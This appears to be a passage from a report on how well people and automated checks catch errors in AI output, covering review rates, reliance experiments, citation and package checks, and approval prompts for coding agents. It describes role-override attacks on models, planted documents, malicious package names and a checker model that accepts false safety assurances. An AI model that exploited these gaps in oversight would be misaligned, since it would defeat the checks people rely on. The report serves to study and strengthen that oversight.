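Software companies keep better records, because developers usually submit each change for someone else to review before it becomes part of the product. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public projects from 224 organizations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of the AI-assisted changes. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for AI-assisted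 changes and 46% for the others. Checking has therefore become less thorough even for changes with no visible sign of AI use. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated changes in a large GitHub dataset received no review at all.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output with AI. Active developers averaged 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The share of changes that developers later reverted fell slightly.

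Over the same period, the share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers took over much of the work and covered 84% of changes by the end.

If human reviewers catch 90% of the defects in the changes they look at, the overall catch rate would have fallen from about 80% to 61%. If the error rate also stayed the same and the automated reviewers caught nothing, roughly four times as many defects per developer would have got through. The extra output and the reduced human review would each account for about half of the increase.

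The reverts show no such pattern. The automated reviewers may have caught many defects, or the AI may have written better code than the people did. But a developer reverts a change only after somebody notices a problem, so the inattention that lets a defect through can also keep it out of the count. He and colleagues acknowledge that reverts miss defects, incidents and hard-to-maintain code. Their figures are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but much weaker evidence that the catch rate did not fall.

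The number of failures can rise even when the revert rate is steady. Reverts per developer rose by an estimated 1.4 times because each developer was producing much more.

### A risk score that can turn 21.7% into zero

Security teams often compress such measurements into a single score so that they can rank one risk against another. Aydin (2025), in *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities*, offers one for seven ways of manipulating an AI's reasoning. The raw score multiplies the share of attacks that succeed by their impact and by a factor for how much AI models differ. Aydin then rescales it:

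inherent risk = 10 × (raw score − lowest raw score) ÷ (highest raw score − lowest raw score).

The category with the lowest raw score always gets an inherent risk of zero, however dangerous it is. In Aydin's results this is Identity Confusion, in which an attacker persuades a model to adopt a role that overrides its limits. These attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time, yet their inherent risk is 0.00. It would still be zero if 90% had succeeded, as long as the other six categories had higher raw scores.

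A category's score also depends on which other categories are on the list. Identity Confusion has a raw score of 0.234 and an inherent risk of zero. If a team added an eighth category with a raw score of 0.1, the inherent risk of Identity Confusion would rise to about 1.5, even though the attack had not changed.

Aydin calculates residual risk by multiplying the inherent risk by the share of attacks that still succeed after a defence is in place. An inherent risk of zero therefore gives a residual risk of zero, even if the defence makes the attacks more successful. In Aydin's tests, the defence typically stopped the Identity Confusion attacks completely, so zero fairly describes the remaining risk. But an organization without that defence would see an inherent risk of zero and might decide it didn't need one.

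The score also leaves out the size of the loss, because Aydin sets the impact of all seven categories to 1. Instead of the score, a team would do better to record the 21.7%, the number of attempts, and its own estimate of the loss from a successful attack.

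## Changing how often people check

An organization that knows its catch rate can try to raise it. Researchers have tested many ways to do this, but their results are easy to misread because they have measured different things. They may record how often people check an answer, how often they accept a wrong one, how often they accept a right one, or how much they say they trust the AI. A change in one of these measures doesn't guarantee a change in any other.

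In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) asked 180 people to make everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment, with help from an AI assistant. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about their preferences. This group spent an average of 55 seconds reading each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the other group. They accepted 76% of the correct recommendations unchanged, compared with 61%, but they also accepted 52% of the recommendations that broke a stated requirement, compared with 39%.

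Stated trust did not differ significantly between the groups, so a company that surveyed its users about trust would have missed the problem. People were also happier with the assistant that asked questions, so a company that surveyed them about satisfaction would have seen the change as an improvement.

A security team should care most about wrong answers accepted, while the share of right answers accepted shows what a safeguard costs.

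### Standing warnings

The easiest intervention is to add a line of text under every answer. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) tested the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." on 186 fourth-year medical students. Each student read three short cases, chose between two diagnoses for each, and then saw feedback presented as ChatGPT's that supported the other diagnosis. Students who saw the warning changed their answer 15.9% of the time, compared with 15.3% for those who didn't.

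This result doesn't justify the word "fail." The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.46 to 2.59, so if 15.3% is the true rate without a warning, the rate with one could be anywhere from about 8% to 32%. The researchers also wrote each case to fit both diagnoses, so ChatGPT's advice wasn't clearly wrong, and the trial measured how often students took advice rather than how often they accepted errors. Students rejected most of the advice even without a warning, which left little for the warning to reduce. A warning might do more for people who accept nearly everything an AI tells them, but the trial can't show that.

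A warning that appears under every answer is unlikely to help much, because it can't help people decide which answers to check. If it has any effect, it should make them doubt right and wrong answers alike.

Vague doubt may not change much either. After the experiment, Zheng and colleagues explained each planted error and asked participants whether they had noticed it. Those who said they had noticed the specific error had accepted the faulty paragraph 24% of the time. Those who said they had only suspected a problem had accepted it 90% of the time, almost as often as those who had noticed nothing (92%). Some of the suspicions may be hindsight, since people reported them only after learning of the error.

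Specific warnings look more promising than general ones, which had the weakest and most mixed effects in a review by Blanchard and colleagues. The review contrasts these results with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which describing where an AI tends to fail improved both error detection and appropriate reliance in three kinds of task. A law firm could replace "AI can make mistakes" with something like "This assistant often misses exceptions to filing deadlines", if it had tested the assistant and found this to be true.

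A specific label can also change behaviour without helping people find errors. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026), in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, studied 149 people in India and the United States who wrote short essays with AI suggestions. Some first saw a chart of the AI's supposed values on matters such as religion and security. Seeing the chart reduced the AI-written share of their essays by an average of 20%. However, most of the suggestions had nothing to do with those values, so people used less of the AI's text without learning which parts to distrust.

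### Answers that admit uncertainty

Unlike a standing notice, a phrase such as "I'm not sure" can appear only where the model has reason for doubt. People respond to such phrases very strongly. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), participants chose between relying on an AI's answer to a trivia question and looking it up themselves. When the answer began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 4% relied on it. "I'm pretty sure it's" raised the share to 52%, and "I am certain it's" raised it to 96%. (All the percentages are multiples of four, which suggests that only about 25 people judged each phrase.)

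That responsiveness helps only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people relied on confidently worded answers 65% of the time on average. To estimate how often people would rely on a confidently worded wrong answer, the researchers multiplied reliance rates by the rate at which each model was confidently wrong. The estimates were nearly 10% for GPT-4o and 40% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. Both models are now old, but the method remains useful because it combines the model's behaviour with the user's.

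The most informative early experiment on hedged answers is *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024). Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most of them saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were right. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me". This group gave the same answer as the AI 74.8% of the time and was right 72.8% of the time. People who saw the AI's answers without hedging gave the same answer 80.9% of the time and were right 63.9% of the time.

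Agreement combines right and wrong answers, but the two figures together allow a rough separation. When the AI is right on half of a set of yes-or-no questions,

wrong answers accepted = agreement − accuracy + 50%.

By this calculation, people accepted about 67% of the AI's wrong answers without hedging and 52% with it, while their acceptance of right answers stayed about the same or rose slightly. These figures are approximate because the published averages are estimates from a statistical model rather than raw counts. People who saw no AI would have matched about 34% of its wrong answers by the same calculation. Without hedging, the AI's wrong answers therefore misled people about a third of the time, and first-person hedging removed nearly half of that effect.

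The researchers placed the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. People in the hedged group reported doing their own web search 34% of the time when an answer sounded unsure and 23% of the time when it didn't. But they were about as accurate on the answers without hedges as on those with them. Hearing the AI sometimes admit doubt may have made them more careful with everything it said. If so, the effect could fade once people get used to it, and a single session is too short to test that.

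The impersonal version, "It's not clear, but it seems", produced smaller changes than the first-person version, and these could have been due to chance. The first-person version also made people less willing to use the AI in future, although their belief in its trustworthiness hardly changed. A company that sells an assistant therefore has a commercial reason to prefer the less effective wording.

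### More detail about uncertainty

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) tested whether showing people exactly where an AI's answer is uncertain helps more than a general indication of uncertainty. The study gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions, and the AI was again right on half of them. One group saw no uncertainty information. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a diagram that scored each argument for and against the answer, or red shading on the words the model had generated with the least confidence.

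| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Questions on which people clicked a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 56% |
| One score | 77% | 55% | No significant change |
| Diagram of arguments | 82% | 52% | 32% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | No significant change |

None of the three displays reduced the acceptance of wrong answers. Shading significantly increased overall agreement with the AI, from 67% to 73%, possibly because a wrong answer with little red looks as though it has passed a test. The researchers deliberately didn't select answers for which the model's uncertainty was accurate, because current models are often overconfident when wrong.

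The diagram greatly reduced link clicks and cut web searches from 34% of questions to 25%, yet people's final answers were about as accurate as without it. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram helped people judge reliability without leaving the page. Outside checking may also have been catching few errors to begin with. One participant who reported "carefully verifying information through web search" got only half of the answers right, no better than guessing. The experiment was too small to rule out a moderate rise in errors. For a security team, a safeguard that discourages people from looking at independent evidence is worth using only if it clearly catches more errors.

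All of these displays would also work less well against an attacker than against ordinary mistakes, because a model is likely to sound certain when it repeats a statement planted in a document it has just read.

Biswas and Lin found that an everyday conversation's subject and purpose predicted users' reactions better than features of the AI's answer did, though neither predicted them well. People seeking technical help were much more likely to question the AI repeatedly than people who wanted help with writing. When an answer expressed uncertainty, the odds that a user would ask for support rather than carry on were 10% higher. The study was observational, so it doesn't show that different wording would have changed users' reactions, but it suggests that people need the most help checking answers when they write reports and briefs.

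### Sources and explanations

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that explanations and source links, which both appear to support an AI's answer, had different effects. The 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Each of Theta's answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

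| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People accepted more wrong answers than right ones when they had no other help, because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong.)

Explanations made people accept more answers, both right and wrong, while links made them accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. People opened a link for only about 28% of the wrong answers that came with links but no explanation. Assuming that only people who opened a link changed their minds, roughly a third of those who opened one did. On wrong answers, people with links spent half a minute longer than people with neither links nor explanations.

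Adding an explanation to the links removed most of the protection, but usability and security teams would judge this differently. If the AI is right 95% of the time and people behave as they did in the experiment, they would end up with the right answer 77% of the time with links and an explanation, and 71% with links alone, so a usability team would add the explanation. A security team would notice that it raises the share of wrong answers people accept from 68% to 77%. The explanation improves average accuracy whenever the AI is right more than about 57% of the time, but it always helps an attacker who can plant a false answer.

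The experiment tested links under favorable conditions, because all the sources were real and relevant and tended to be accurate. Links would probably protect people less when a source only seems to support a wrong answer, as in Chanda's experiment, or when an attacker wrote the source.

People accepted wrong answers less often when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one wrong answer included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Kim and colleagues suggest pointing out such inconsistencies to users. This would help with careless errors, but someone who writes a false statement on purpose will probably make it consistent.

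In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found an even worse balance of harm to benefit among 111 medical students who were new to diagnosis. Misleading AI explanations significantly reduced the students' accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. Beginners are the most likely to want an explanation and have the least knowledge to check it against.

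Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also warns that an explanation can be readable and persuasive while misrepresenting how the model reached its answer. Kim and colleagues produced their explanations for wrong answers by asking ChatGPT why those answers were correct.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations don't always increase overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues argued in 2023 that people decide whether to engage with an explanation by weighing the effort against the benefit, and tested this in five studies with 731 people. In most of the studies, participants had to find the exit of a maze with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong.

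If an AI recommends an exit from a large maze and highlights the path to it, anyone can check whether the path goes through a wall in much less time than it would take to solve the maze. In a small maze, the highlighted path saves almost no effort, because solving the maze is about as easy as checking the path. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance when the task was hard and the explanation was easy to check. Overreliance rose when they made the explanations harder to use, and fell when they paid people more for being right.

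The theory accounts for much of what happened in Kim's experiment. A link to an official population page makes the claim easier to check, but an explanation that Brazil has 213 million people doesn't, because the reader then has to verify that figure too. The same distinction fits the Irons experiment, where passages from the article helped reviewers more than the AI's justification did.

It also gives designers a practical test, which is whether a person with the explanation could show that the answer is wrong faster than they could answer the question without the AI. A quotation with its page number passes, as long as the reader can open the page. A paragraph about why a case supports the client's argument fails, because the lawyer would still have to read the case.

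Making checking easy doesn't help if people don't think it's worthwhile. In the maze studies, the researchers could raise the benefit of checking by paying a bonus. At work, the benefit often goes to someone other than the person checking, such as the associate's client.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing designs make users think for themselves before or while they see the AI's answer. The best-known test is by Buçinca and colleagues (2021), who asked 199 people to make decisions about the nutritional content of meals with help from a simulated AI. They tried three designs, in which people had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's, wait for its suggestion, or click a button if they wanted to see it.

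Cognitive forcing significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice, compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. Users gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than those who don't, so the method may be least effective for the employees who most need it.

Users' dislike of cognitive forcing is a security problem as well as a commercial one. An employee who finds the office assistant slow can paste the question into a chatbot on her phone, where the employer has no controls. A firm could limit this by using cognitive forcing only where an error would be expensive, by the same reasoning as the cost rule for checks.

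Deciding before seeing the AI's answer probably works because it gives people something to compare that answer with. In Xu's skin experiment, more physicians deferred to the AI when they saw its answer before forming their own view. Cognitive forcing also has an advantage over uncertainty displays and sources, because a person's first answer doesn't depend on anything the model or an attacker has written.

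People can answer a question before seeing the AI's output only if they know something about the subject. An associate can write down what she thinks a statute requires before she reads the AI's memo. But she can't guess which unreported cases exist, so she needs an independent source to check the memo's citations.

*VArify* (Lee, Lam and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model system for food scientists that invites users to inspect the facts it has retrieved before it reveals its conclusion. The six researchers who tried it examined evidence before the reveal and traced some discrepancies to their origin, but the study had no comparison group and didn't measure how many errors they caught. Lee and colleagues also observed that people can't notice missing information if neither the system nor their own memory contains it, a limit that applies to any such tool.

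The clarifying questions in Zheng's experiment show that an interruption alone isn't enough to make people check. Answering the two questions took effort, but they were about what people wanted, not whether the recommendation was correct. Participants accepted 60% of recommendations with an error in a part the questions had covered, and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. After telling the assistant that they wanted to install a lock themselves, people seem to have been satisfied with a recommendation that respected that wish, and to have missed that the lock would arrive a week too late.

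By contrast, Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work in which people got better at recognizing flawed claims when questions prompted them to reason about an AI's answer. A law firm could have its assistant ask "Which sentence in the judgment supports this?" instead of "Would you like a more formal tone?" Nobody appears to have tested whether lawyers would still answer such a question properly after a hundred briefs.

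### Training

Training is attractive because it needs no change to the software. Aydin (2025), in *Think First, Verify Always*, gave 76 people a three-minute lesson that taught them to reason for themselves before using AI and to confirm important information independently. Another 75 people had a three-minute lesson on software updates, backups and passwords. Everyone then took the same 18-question quiz. The first group scored 65.3% and the second 57.4%, a difference of about 1.4 questions, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

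The quiz came straight after the lesson, when people remember it best, and covered subjects that only one group had just studied. That group would probably score higher for that reason alone, so a higher score does not show that they gained a broader skill. Aydin acknowledges that the trial tested immediate comprehension and not long-term changes in behaviour.

Some of the gain had little to do with checking. The largest improvement, from 36% to 52%, was on ethical responsibility, where Aydin credited answers that reflected values such as fairness and consent. Scores on the awareness questions, which covered recognizing threats, rose from 57.8% to 62.0%, a difference that could easily be chance. Aydin also reports that trained people were significantly less likely to choose an option that involved surveillance of employees (22.4%, compared with 32.0%), but with groups of this size, a gap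 that large would appear by chance almost one time in five.

The strongest result was on the integrity questions, where scores rose from 43.4% to 54.4%. These questions covered validating information, which is closest to the behaviour a security team wants. But choosing "confirm it through another channel" in a quiz takes no effort, whereas doing it at work means finding the other channel, waiting for a reply and perhaps missing a deadline. The quiz didn't measure whether people accepted fewer wrong AI answers or began to reject right ones.

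Aydin recommends that AI companies replace passive warnings with a standard prompt, "Think First, Verify Always." But that prompt would be another standing notice, and the trial tested only a lesson.

Security teams have much better evidence from phishing, where they can send employees a harmless fake message and record who clicks. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) ran ten such campaigns over eight months with more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organization. Employees who got training after clicking failed later tests only 1.7 percentage points less often than those who got none. Having recently completed the annual security course made no significant difference. Most people spent very little time on the training page.

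An earlier study by Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2022) followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months. Those offered training after they clicked became more likely to fall for later messages, possibly because they felt the company was protecting them. The study also found that employees' reports of suspicious messages were a practical way to detect new attacks quickly, which supports the earlier arithmetic about reporting. An organization might get more from teaching people where to report a false AI answer than from teaching them to recognize one.

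Training people to check AI answers should, if anything, be harder than training them to spot phishing. A phishing message comes from a stranger, and employees can delete it without missing it, whereas a wrong AI answer comes from a tool that they chose to use and that is usually right. An AI answer does, however, give people more time to think than a message that demands a password within the hour.

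Teaching people to distrust AI in general doesn't solve the problem either. Blanchard and colleagues describe research by Spearing and colleagues on warning people about AI as a source. The warnings lowered people's stated trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false content that an AI had written.

The doctors in the Pakistani trial had 20 hours of AI training, 400 times as much as Aydin's participants, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. To test a lesson fairly, researchers would wait several weeks, plant errors in ordinary work without announcing when, and compare how trained and untrained staff handle both wrong and right AI answers. None of the AI training trials described here did this.

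### Choosing between them

The law firm's best first step would be to put a link to the full judgment beside every citation and leave out the assistant's explanation of why the case is relevant until the lawyer asks for it. For the few cases on which an argument depends, the associate could write one sentence on what she thinks the law is before she opens the memo. A short lesson could use the firm's own test results to show the errors this assistant makes. None of these steps would bring the acceptance of wrong answers close to zero. Even with links alone, Kim's participants accepted more than two-thirds of the wrong answers.

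The percentages in the table come from different tasks with different error rates, so they show the direction of each effect better than its relative size.

| Intervention | Effect on wrong answers accepted | Cost | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing warning | Not measured; no detectable change in advice-taking | Almost nothing | Weak: one trial of 186 students, with ambiguous cases |
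| Warning about AI as a source | No significant reduction in the influence of false content | Lower trust in AI generally | Limited: known here from a review |
| First-person uncertainty | Fell from roughly 67% to 52%, by calculation | People less willing to use the AI | Moderate: one experiment, 404 people, AI answers from 2023 |
| Detailed uncertainty display | No reduction found: 52% without, 52% to 57% with | Fewer outside checks with the diagram | Moderate: one experiment, 192 people |
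| Explanation alone | Rose from 78% to 83% | Fewer follow-up questions | Fairly strong: 308 people, in line with earlier studies |
| Links alone | Fell from 78% to 68% | About half a minute more per wrong answer | Moderate: same experiment, with mostly accurate sources |
| Links and explanation | Almost unchanged: 78% to 77% | Similar extra time | Moderate: same experiment |
| Explanation that is cheap to check | Fell when the task was hard | Designers must find one for each task | Moderate: five studies, 731 people, mostly mazes |
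| Cognitive forcing | Fell | More effort; users disliked the most effective designs | Moderate: 199 people with a simulated AI; little testing with language models |
| Clarifying questions about preferences | Rose from 39% to 52% | Less time spent reviewing | Moderate: one experiment, 180 people |
| Three-minute lesson | Not measured; quiz scores rose by 7.9 points | Three minutes per person | Weak for behaviour at work: 151 people, immediate quiz |
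| Phishing training | Failures fell by 1.7 points in one field study and rose in another | Staff time, every year | Strong for phishing, indirect for AI answers |

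## Adding checks that do not depend on attention

People in the experiments accepted at least half of the wrong answers even when those answers included links or hedging. Organizations should therefore look first for controls that work when nobody is paying attention.

Hospitals already rank safety measures this way. The University of New Mexico's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement* puts removing unnecessary steps and designs that make the wrong action impossible in its strongest group. Redundancy and software changes come in the middle, and double checks come last. The *Action Hierarchy Tool* from CMPA, a Canadian doctors' association, puts warnings, new policies and training at the bottom because they rely on people remembering to do the task correctly.

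### An order of preference

A similar order suits AI outputs. In the law firm example, it could look like this:

1. **Remove the risky action.** The assistant no longer supplies phone numbers or web addresses for client emails. A template inserts them from a directory that the firm maintains.
2. **Check automatically.** Software looks up every citation and blocks the filing while any of them remains unconfirmed.
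3. **Limit the damage.** The assistant can draft an email but can't send it, and it can read only the files for the case in hand.
4. **Require an independent second route.** Another lawyer works out the appeal deadline from the court's rules without seeing the assistant's answer.
5. **Rely on vigilance.** The partner reads the brief carefully.

The main argument for this order is that a lookup works just as well when errors are rare. With the firm's better model, lawyers caught 60% of 20 invented cases a year, so eight reached court. Suppose software now finds 95% of them before the lawyers see the draft. Even if the lawyers then stopped checking altogether, only one a year would reach court. A lookup also takes almost no effort, so employees have less reason to skip it, and a confident tone doesn't affect its result.

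Having a second person work out the answer independently ranks above vigilance because it works the same way as cognitive forcing. In CMPA's example of a double check, one person calculates a dose and another reviews the calculation. If the second person instead worked out the dose from the prescription, an error in the first calculation couldn't mislead them.

The medical hierarchy is a framework rather than an experimental result. Lan et al. (2025) write in *Using the hierarchy of intervention effectiveness to improve the quality of recommendations* that, under this framework, changing a system is considered more effective than changing people. They add that "people cannot be expected to compensate for weak systems".

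Removing an action also removes its benefits, so doing so makes most sense where the AI adds little, as with a phone number the firm already has. Software can't look up what a patient said, so a clinic would have to go straight to limiting the damage, for example by keeping the audio until the doctor has signed the note.

### Citations: existence, quotation, meaning

The easiest thing to check is whether a cited case exists. Free Law Project's *Citation Lookup and Verification API* can find and look up every citation in a block of text, so a firm could run it on every draft. The software should also compare the case name with the record, because the citation may belong to a different case. For academic references, *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) recommends following the DOI (a permanent identifier) or web address first, then comparing the authors, year and page numbers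 with an index.

A failed lookup doesn't prove that a source is invented. In LawNext's *LawDroid Launches CiteCheck AI* (2025), a reviewer tried a checker that correctly flagged made-up citations but also flagged real cases that had only a Westlaw number or an abbreviated name. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), eight of 75 references that an automated check had labelled as hallucinated were real.

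*Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes a checker that labels citations "existing", "fabricated" or, for partial matches, "unresolved". The "existing" label was right 97% of the time, "fabricated" 88% and "unresolved" only 43%. Software should therefore block a filing when it can't find a citation, rather than delete the citation. The block should stay until someone removes the citation or attaches the decision from an official source, a rule that Schwartz's firm lacked.

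The next check is whether the quoted words appear in the source. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026) describes a real filing that cites *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg* correctly but attributes to it a quotation that isn't in the opinion. An ordinary text comparison would find this without any AI if the software has the full opinion and allows for omissions marked in the quotation.

Automated citation checks are limited by their access to the cited text. Liu and colleagues gave an AI agent built on GPT-5 brief excerpts with planted errors. It caught 95.2% of misquotations, even though most differed from the original by only a word or two. It caught only 52.8% of wrong page numbers, partly because it lacked page information. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* suggests that courts provide free access to the official versions of opinions.

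The agent also raised many false alarms. It found 84.4% of the errors overall, but its F1 score, which combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right, was only 55.0%. By these figures, about 41% of its flags were right. A quarter of the citations in the test contained errors, and in an ordinary brief, with fewer errors, the share of correct flags would be lower.

The hardest check is whether the source supports the claim. Verma tested this with 14 configurations of AI models. When Verma replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When Verma changed only the page number within the right case, they detected 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept a wrong page if it discussed the same topic.

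Models that caught more of these errors often flagged more valid citations too. On court opinions, GPT-4o caught 60.6% of the wrong page numbers but also flagged 34.9% of valid citations, while Claude Opus 4.6 caught 36.5% and flagged 4.1%. A firm checking 2,000 valid citations a year would get about 700 false alarms from GPT-4o and about 80 from Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models may do better. A wrong page number isn't the same as a misstated ruling, but finding either requires reading the passage closely.

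Checking scientific claims is no easier. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) found free full texts for only 57.6% of references. The paper's tool gave correct verdicts 71% of the time in a test on eight manuscripts.

The firm can therefore let existence and quotation checks block a filing, but should use a meaning check only to decide which cases a lawyer reads first. It should also label results carefully. The checker that LawNext tried puts a green "Verified" label on each citation it finds, which a hurried partner could take to mean the case supports the argument. "Case exists, support not checked" would be safer.

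### Software packages and web addresses

For software packages, an existence check gives very little protection, because the lookup succeeds as soon as an attacker has registered the name.

In Raj and Sahu's tests of two small models, their detector flagged 179 of 823 package mentions as hallucinated. Checking whether each name exists on PyPI would have missed 90 of these, because those names were already registered.

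The figure of half depends partly on a single name, pil, which accounts for 36 of those 90 mentions and resembles the name programmers use in code for the genuine package Pillow. Without pil, the share already registered falls to 38%. Raj and Sahu didn't check whether any of the registered packages were malicious, and some may be legitimate. An existence check would still have passed all 90.

The detector looks up the package name, then examines the package's record if it exists. The number of maintainers listed in the record and whether it links to a GitHub project provided most of the useful information. A simple rule using only these two features did as well as the machine-learning classifier. But attackers may be able to make a record look genuine, and the detector can flag legitimate new packages for months.

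Code often refers to a package by a different name from the one used to install it. For example, programmers import cv2 but install opencv-python. Raj and Sahu's detector translates the name used in code only if the registry has no package with that name. If it translated the name before checking the registry, it could approve opencv-python while the developer installed an attacker's package called cv2.

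A minimum age for packages adds protection that doesn't depend on how convincing a package's record looks. A company could block any package first published in the past 90 days, which gives researchers and registries time to find malware. This would have stopped the package in the Softjourn case, which was a few days old, but not one an attacker had registered a year earlier.

An approved list is stricter still, because developers can install only packages that someone has already vetted. The list also specifies versions, since a trusted project can change hands. A person still has to be careful, but only once per new package rather than at every installation. Whoever vets a package should start from the project's official documentation, not from the AI's recommendation.

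Web addresses need similar checks. Verma cites evidence that leading models still produce made-up ones. Software can test whether an address works, but a fraudster's website would pass that test, so the software should also compare the whole domain with a list of official addresses and show any address that isn't on the list as plain text rather than a link. Even a correct domain isn't enough if outsiders can publish there, as they could with shared ChatGPT conversations.

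### Proof checkers

A proof checker such as Lean can check a mathematical proof automatically. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program tests whether every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. If the proof passes, readers no longer have to trust the author's reasoning, whether the author is a professor or an AI model.

Someone must still confirm that the formal statement matches what the author meant. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. If the author forgets the word "primes" and asks only for two whole numbers, the statement becomes trivial, because any such number is 1 plus the number before it, and the checker will correctly accept a very short proof.

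Definitions can cause subtler mistakes. In Lean, subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0 if both are natural numbers, because natural numbers can't be negative. A reader who doesn't know this could misread a formula that looks familiar. The reader should also check whether the proof relies on added assumptions. But the reader is checking a statement and its definitions, which may fill a page, instead of a proof that may fill hundreds.

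### A second AI as the checker

Few fields have anything like a proof checker, and a second AI used to check the first may accept its false assurances. In Liu and Gao's October 2026 study of models auditing code with another tool's notes, one model, deepseek-chat, disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances that the code was safe.

The model could usually recognize a false assurance. When asked to check each claim separately, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. Like the students in Skitka's simulator, it seems to have missed false assurances mostly because it didn't check them. One other model, qwen-plus, disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms, so the pattern isn't universal.

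Telling the model to be careful didn't reliably help. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised its accuracy from 64% to 82% on the first set of vulnerable code, but only from 38% to 45% on a new set, an increase that could be chance. Checking the claims in a separate step, then showing the model which ones the code contradicted, worked better, raising accuracy from 54% to 66% on code the researchers hadn't used before. Accuracy also rose from 78% to 84% for qwen-plus, but that could be chance.

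Checking with a second model also adds little if both models make the same mistakes. Suppose each model misses 10% of errors. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of errors get past both. If the second model misses 84% of the errors the first missed, 8.4% of all errors get past both.

Raj and Sahu observed a failure rate of this size when they used one model as a backup for another. When a small Llama model kept naming suspicious packages, they passed the request to a larger Llama model, which also failed on 71 of 85 requests (84%). The requests were difficult, and many were designed to provoke errors. The larger model was also writing new code rather than checking the first model's answer. The figure is therefore more useful as an illustration of the problem than as an estimate of how often an AI checker would fail.

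Raj and Sahu recommend checking a model's output with a model from a different family, but Churilov's data suggest that choosing a different family does not reliably reduce shared errors. Of the package names that either of two Anthropic models invented, both invented 17.6%. For a DeepSeek model and an OpenAI model, the overlap was 34.2%. An organization would do better to give both models the same planted errors and count how many they both miss.

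Two models that read the same planted document may both repeat its false claim. Giving the checking model separate evidence, such as the court's own database, should help more than switching to another company's model.

### Approval prompts

AI agents often ask a person for approval before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approved 97% of these requests. When the agent presented a plan instead, they rejected 39% of the plans. A plan is easier to judge because people know what they wanted, while they may not understand a single command.

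Most of the requests behind the 97% approval rate were probably safe, so the rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while an automatic check blocked 89% of them. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

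Using both checks would have been hardly better than using the automatic one alone. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands the software missed, so the two checks together would have stopped 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes were unrelated to the software's, the testers should have caught about 16, so the commands the software missed were apparently harder for people too.

These results come from Anthropic, which sells the product. The testers had no project of their own to protect, so developers might do better on their own code. Anthropic also gives no comparable figure for how often the automatic check blocks safe commands. But the gap is too large for moderately more careful users to close.

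Frequent prompts may become less effective because people learn that approving is nearly always right. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points as they gained experience, and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same period. Some reviewers may have learned correctly that the agents' code was good, but the drop in comments suggests they were also looking less closely.

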